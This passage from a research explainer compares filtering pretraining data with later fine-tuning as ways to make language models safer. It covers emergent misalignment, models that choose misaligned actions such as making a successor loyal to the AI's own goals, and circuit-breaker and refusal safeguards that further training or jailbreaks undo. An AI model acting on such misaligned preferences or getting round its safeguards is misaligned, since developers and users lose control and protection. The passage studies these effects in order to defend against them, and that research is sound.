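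Experts then compared answers to 150 new questions from models trained with and without this set, not knowing which model had written each answer. They preferred the model trained with it in 51.3 percent of judgments and the other in 14.4 percent. Standard tests showed no broad loss of ability. Adding 5,400 pairs of preferred and rejected answers produced a further gain, but it was not statistically significant. A year of expert work costs much more than the fine-tuning, so the objection to the cost of PALMS still applies.

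### How far the comparison with translation holds

For language models, the nearest equivalent of a lower BLEU score is a lower score on general tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. Either score can stay almost unchanged while the model gets worse in other ways. BLEU hardly moved when translation models began to assign one person the gender of another person's pronoun, and general ability tests don't measure whether a language model gives malicious advice. Two tests of unwanted behaviour may also disagree. Schreiber and Goldstein found a loss of alignment or truthfulness in 15 cases, but a loss of both in only five of them.

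Emergent misalignment is a form of over-generalisation, like that gender error. A set of bad advice about cars fits both the narrow rule "give bad advice about cars" and the broad rule "behave like a bad character". Added context can rule out the broad rule, as a second person of a different gender did in translation. An educational purpose seems to do the same for insecure code, because writing flawed code for a class is not a sign of bad character.

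An error can spread further in a general language model than in a translation model. A translation has to match its source, so an engineer can list the people in a sentence and check each one. A general model can answer any question, and no test covers every kind of answer. This also limits early stopping, because Schreiber and Goldstein could choose a safe stopping point only by testing for the misalignment they already expected.

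Engineers can't easily confine the change either. Lattice rescoring works for gender because the alternative translations differ in only a few words. But a good and a bad answer to a request for advice may share almost no sentences, so there is no short list of variants to choose from.

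## Filtering pretraining data or fine-tuning afterwards

A developer can change the text a language model learns from instead of correcting the model after pretraining. This corresponds to debiasing a translation corpus, and it has the same drawback on a larger scale. Developers usually do it by filtering out unwanted documents before training starts.

### How a filter works

A classifier, usually a small model trained on labelled examples, scores each document by how likely it is to be unwanted. The developer chooses a threshold and drops every document that scores above it. Alternatively, the developer can keep these documents but multiply their loss by a fraction, so that they influence the model less.

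The classifier can miss unwanted documents, which then stay in the corpus, or flag harmless ones, which removes text the model could have learned from. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

As an invented example, take a corpus of a billion documents, of which 10 million are unwanted.

| Threshold | Unwanted documents caught | Harmless documents flagged | Unwanted documents left | Harmless documents lost | Share of removed documents that were unwanted |
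|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.2% | 2 million | 2 million | 80% |
| Medium | 95% | 2% | 500,000 | 19.8 million | 32% |
| Low | 99% | 10% | 100,000 | 99 million | 9% |

At the medium threshold, the filter wrongly removes only 2 percent of harmless documents, yet two thirds of what it removes is harmless, because harmless documents outnumber unwanted ones by 99 to 1. Moving to the low threshold removes another 400,000 unwanted documents and another 79 million harmless ones, or about 200 harmless documents for each unwanted one. The harmless documents lost are also unlikely to be random, because a filter for a dangerous part of a science will mostly discard ordinary text about that science.

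O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter for one dangerous scientific topic. They used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from papers on the topic. About 92 percent of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in the corpus without further checks. In the full version of the filter, a classifier was then applied to the rest. Because the keyword search takes so little computing, building and running this filter took only 0.83 percent as much computing as training the model.

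On a labelled test set, the keyword list caught 98 percent of the documents on the topic, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were about it. These rates don't carry over directly to the corpus, where the topic is much rarer but most other documents are easier to tell apart from it. The classifier's threshold determined how much of the flagged text to keep. In the final phase of pretraining, which uses higher-quality text, the keyword list alone removed 9.4 percent of documents. Adding the classifier reduced this to 5.0 percent with a threshold of 0.0105 and to 2.0 percent with a threshold of 0.5. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so they used the lower threshold in their main experiments.

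### Removing a dangerous topic

They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. Filtering lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the topic from 43.0 percent to about 35 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent. In a harder format that doesn't show the model the options side by side, accuracy fell from 36.3 percent to roughly the level of guessing. Depending on the version of the filter, the filtered models' average scores on general tests ranged from 0.5 points below the unfiltered model's score to 1.8 points above it.

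For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues added a safeguard called circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking trains LoRA modules to scramble the model's internal activity when it processes text on the topic. At first the two approaches worked about equally well, but further training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, whereas the filtered models still lacked the knowledge afterwards. The filtered models also substantially resisted 10,000 updates on text about the removed topic itself, lasting more than ten times as long as the post-training safeguards.

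The likely reason is that a safeguard added later leaves the knowledge in the model, so further training only has to make it accessible again. After filtering, further training has to teach the model the subject. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 updates is not very many in absolute terms, and expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power.

A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt. Models with circuit breaking resisted this, but no model resisted further training combined with a prompt containing the information.

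*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Rathi and Radford similar to the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Rathi and Radford also found that filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in larger models, up to 1.8 billion parameters.

### Toxic language and harmful requests

Filtering has a weaker record when the aim is to shape how a model behaves. Researchers first turned to pretraining because correcting toxic language afterwards had only partly worked. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) reports that further training on non-toxic text made models less likely to produce toxic text unprompted, but that they could still produce it when prompted.

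Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested whether it was better to shape a model's behaviour during pretraining than to fine-tune it afterwards. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens and tried to reduce toxic language, personal information and badly formatted Python code in their output. A program scored every sentence or line of the training text, and the researchers compared several ways of using the scores.

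Filtering out the documents with the worst average scores reduced unwanted output well, but on two of the three tasks it also reduced general ability more than any other method. Giving badly scored text less weight hardly reduced unwanted output and made the models worse in general. The best method overall, conditional training, kept all the text and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each sentence. When used, the model starts from the "good" marker, much as a translation model can start from a marker for formal language. Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score to 0.0011, from 0.0141 with ordinary training.

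Korbak and colleagues also took ordinary models partway through pretraining and used the markers only for the remainder. On personal information, where lower scores are better, the model with markers throughout scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 with markers in the second half of training and 0.0023 with markers in the last tenth. Starting earlier gave better scores, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the model with markers throughout was also trained on two to ten times as many markers as the other two.

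In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately added toxic text to the training data. They trained models with about a billion parameters on the same amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from the forum 4chan, which made up between 0 and 25 percent of the total. They then tried to make each model less toxic. The table shows toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100.

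| Later correction | Clean pretraining data | 10% toxic pretraining data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Before correction, the model trained with toxic text was more toxic than the one trained without it, but after every kind of correction it was less toxic. Li and colleagues think a model represents toxicity more distinctly after seeing more of it, so a correction can target toxicity without disturbing much else. Their explanation is supported by tests in which simple classifiers detected toxic text from a model's internal activity more accurately if the model had been trained with such text. Steering, which shifts this internal activity away from toxicity while the model generates text, benefited less once toxic text exceeded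 10 percent of the training data.

Supervised fine-tuning, the method closest to training on a small trusted set, gained less than two points. Those runs used general instruction data instead of examples chosen to reduce toxicity, so they do not show how much a curated set would benefit.

Removing harmful text can also make a model worse at refusing harmful requests. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for harm from 0 to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of it. They then gave all the models the same kind of safety fine-tuning, after which almost all attacks failed. To see whether this would last, they trained the models further on school mathematics problems and repeated the attacks.

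| Pretraining data | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| All the web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten versions of riskier text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education texts | 20.0% |

The rewritten versions explain sensitive material in context, for example as a conversation between a parent and a child about a lynching. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model doesn't learn how to respond to harmful text if it has never seen any.

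They also marked harmful passages with a tag and had the model avoid continuations likely to lead to the tag. About 8 percent of attacks succeeded when they used the tags in pretraining, and about 30 percent when they added the tags only in fine-tuning. The model with the lower rate also seems to have been trained on the rewritten text and refusals, so the tags may not account for the whole difference.

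### Knowledge and preferences

Filtering worked for O'Brien and colleagues' topic but not for toxicity or refusals. They suggest this is because precise knowledge comes from a small share of documents, so a filter can prevent a model from ever learning it, whereas toxicity and compliance with harmful requests don't require particular facts. The model can already behave either way, and training changes which is more likely.

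They tested this on Maini and colleagues' models. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than the unfiltered one, and it was easier to attack with a prompt full of harmful examples. The same explanation fits gender in translation. A translation model needs both *Arzt* and *Ärztin* (the masculine and feminine German words for "doctor"), and deleting unbalanced sentences from the training corpus only strengthened the masculine default.

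If this account is right, filtering should have little effect on preferences, and developers should be able to change them just as well after pretraining. Korbak and colleagues' results already cast some doubt on both predictions. Two experiments from 2026 test these predictions with larger models.

Pretraining text includes a lot of writing about AI, from science fiction to research on AI risk. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied this material in the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They asked the models to choose between two actions as an AI assistant, such as making a successor system loyal to its developers' goals or to the assistant's own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training. They based the texts they added on the situations in the first group of questions and did not use the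 second group when writing them.

| Pretraining text | Questions related to the added texts | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Texts about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Texts about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering clearly changed a preference here, which the simple version of the distinction doesn't predict. But adding good examples, which made up about 1 percent of the training text, had a much larger effect than removing bad ones. This advantage remained after post-training. When prompted to behave well, the model trained on the positive texts chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the unfiltered model.

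Timing mattered little in this study. Without that prompt, the post-trained model scored 13.2 percent if it was trained on positive texts throughout pretraining, and 15.2 percent if it was trained on about a tenth as many in a short extra phase at the end. This supports the idea that preferences can change late, although the short phase used 500 million tokens of positive text, far more than a small trusted set. The positive texts also did not protect models from emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour after narrow fine-tuning.

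In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found that timing mattered a great deal. They wrote a "constitution" of values for an assistant and had a language model comment on pretraining documents in the assistant's voice. They added these comments to about 10 percent of the documents. They trained one model with 3 billion parameters on the comments throughout pretraining, and another on the same comments only in the final phase. They trained two more models without comments, and excluded harmful documents from the training data of one of them. All four models had the same post-training.

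In moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data, the model trained on the comments throughout chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the one trained on them late. Neither the late comments nor filtering brought any improvement. In a smaller experiment, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and a fifth of the text, the gap between early and late comments was only about 4 points. Late comments worked at least as well as early ones for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

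Values are preferences, so under this distinction late training should work for them too, but they may partly behave like knowledge. When Minder and colleagues removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution, the early model still cited that article 21 percent as often as usual, whereas the model without comments never did. But pretraining wasn't sufficient by itself, since the improvement on dilemmas appeared only when the post-training examples were in the same style as the comments.

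The two studies also tested different things. Tice and colleagues trained models on texts that showed an AI making the kind of choice they tested, while Minder and colleagues tested whether models could apply general principles to new situations. Late training may be enough to teach a particular choice but not values that must carry over to unfamiliar cases. Neither study tested this directly, and both used models far smaller than current commercial ones.

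*No Safe Dose* (2026) reports an exception on the other side of the distinction. Image generators trained without any unsafe images still produced some unsafe output, and fine-tuning them on only safe images increased the rate. A model can perhaps assemble an unsafe picture from ordinary parts, but it can't easily work out a precise technical fact from unrelated text. The effect of filtering is therefore most likely to last when the model can't reconstruct the missing material from what remains.

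### Cost, access and durability

Running a filter takes little compute, but benefiting from it requires a complete training run. Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their runs took about 20,000 GPU-hours on H100s. O'Brien and colleagues trained all their models, which were small by current standards, under a computing contract worth $476,000. If a developer later discovers that the filter removed the wrong text, fixing the model requires more pretraining, whereas an engineer can correct a small fine-tuning set and fine-tune again.

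Filtering also requires the whole corpus and control over pretraining, which few people outside the company that made the model have. Anyone who can download a model's weights can fine-tune it on a small dataset, and can also undo a safeguard that depends on fine-tuning. Safeguards against dangerous knowledge therefore need to be most durable in models with public weights.

Preferences are often easy to disturb and to restore. When Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples, the success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent. Models that had seen the comments from the start of pretraining showed no clear protection, whereas Maini and colleagues found that safety pretraining reduced the damage from later training. When Minder and colleagues mixed 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data,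 the success rate stayed at about 2 percent. Developers can do the same if they control all later training, but they can't make other people do it.

| | Filtering pretraining data | Fine-tuning on a small set |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Little for the filter, but a complete training run | Usually minutes or hours |
| Access | The full corpus and the pretraining system | The model's weights and the small set |
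| Correcting a mistake | More pretraining, or a new run | Another short run from the saved model |
| Durability for precise knowledge | High in the language models tested | Low, because the knowledge remains in the model |
| Durability for preferences | Mixed | Often low unless later training includes some of the same examples |

Developers can both filter the pretraining data and fine-tune afterwards. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal data from the pretraining corpus, then training one copy of the pretrained model on examples of the principles it should follow and another for general ability. The developers used distillation to combine the two copies.
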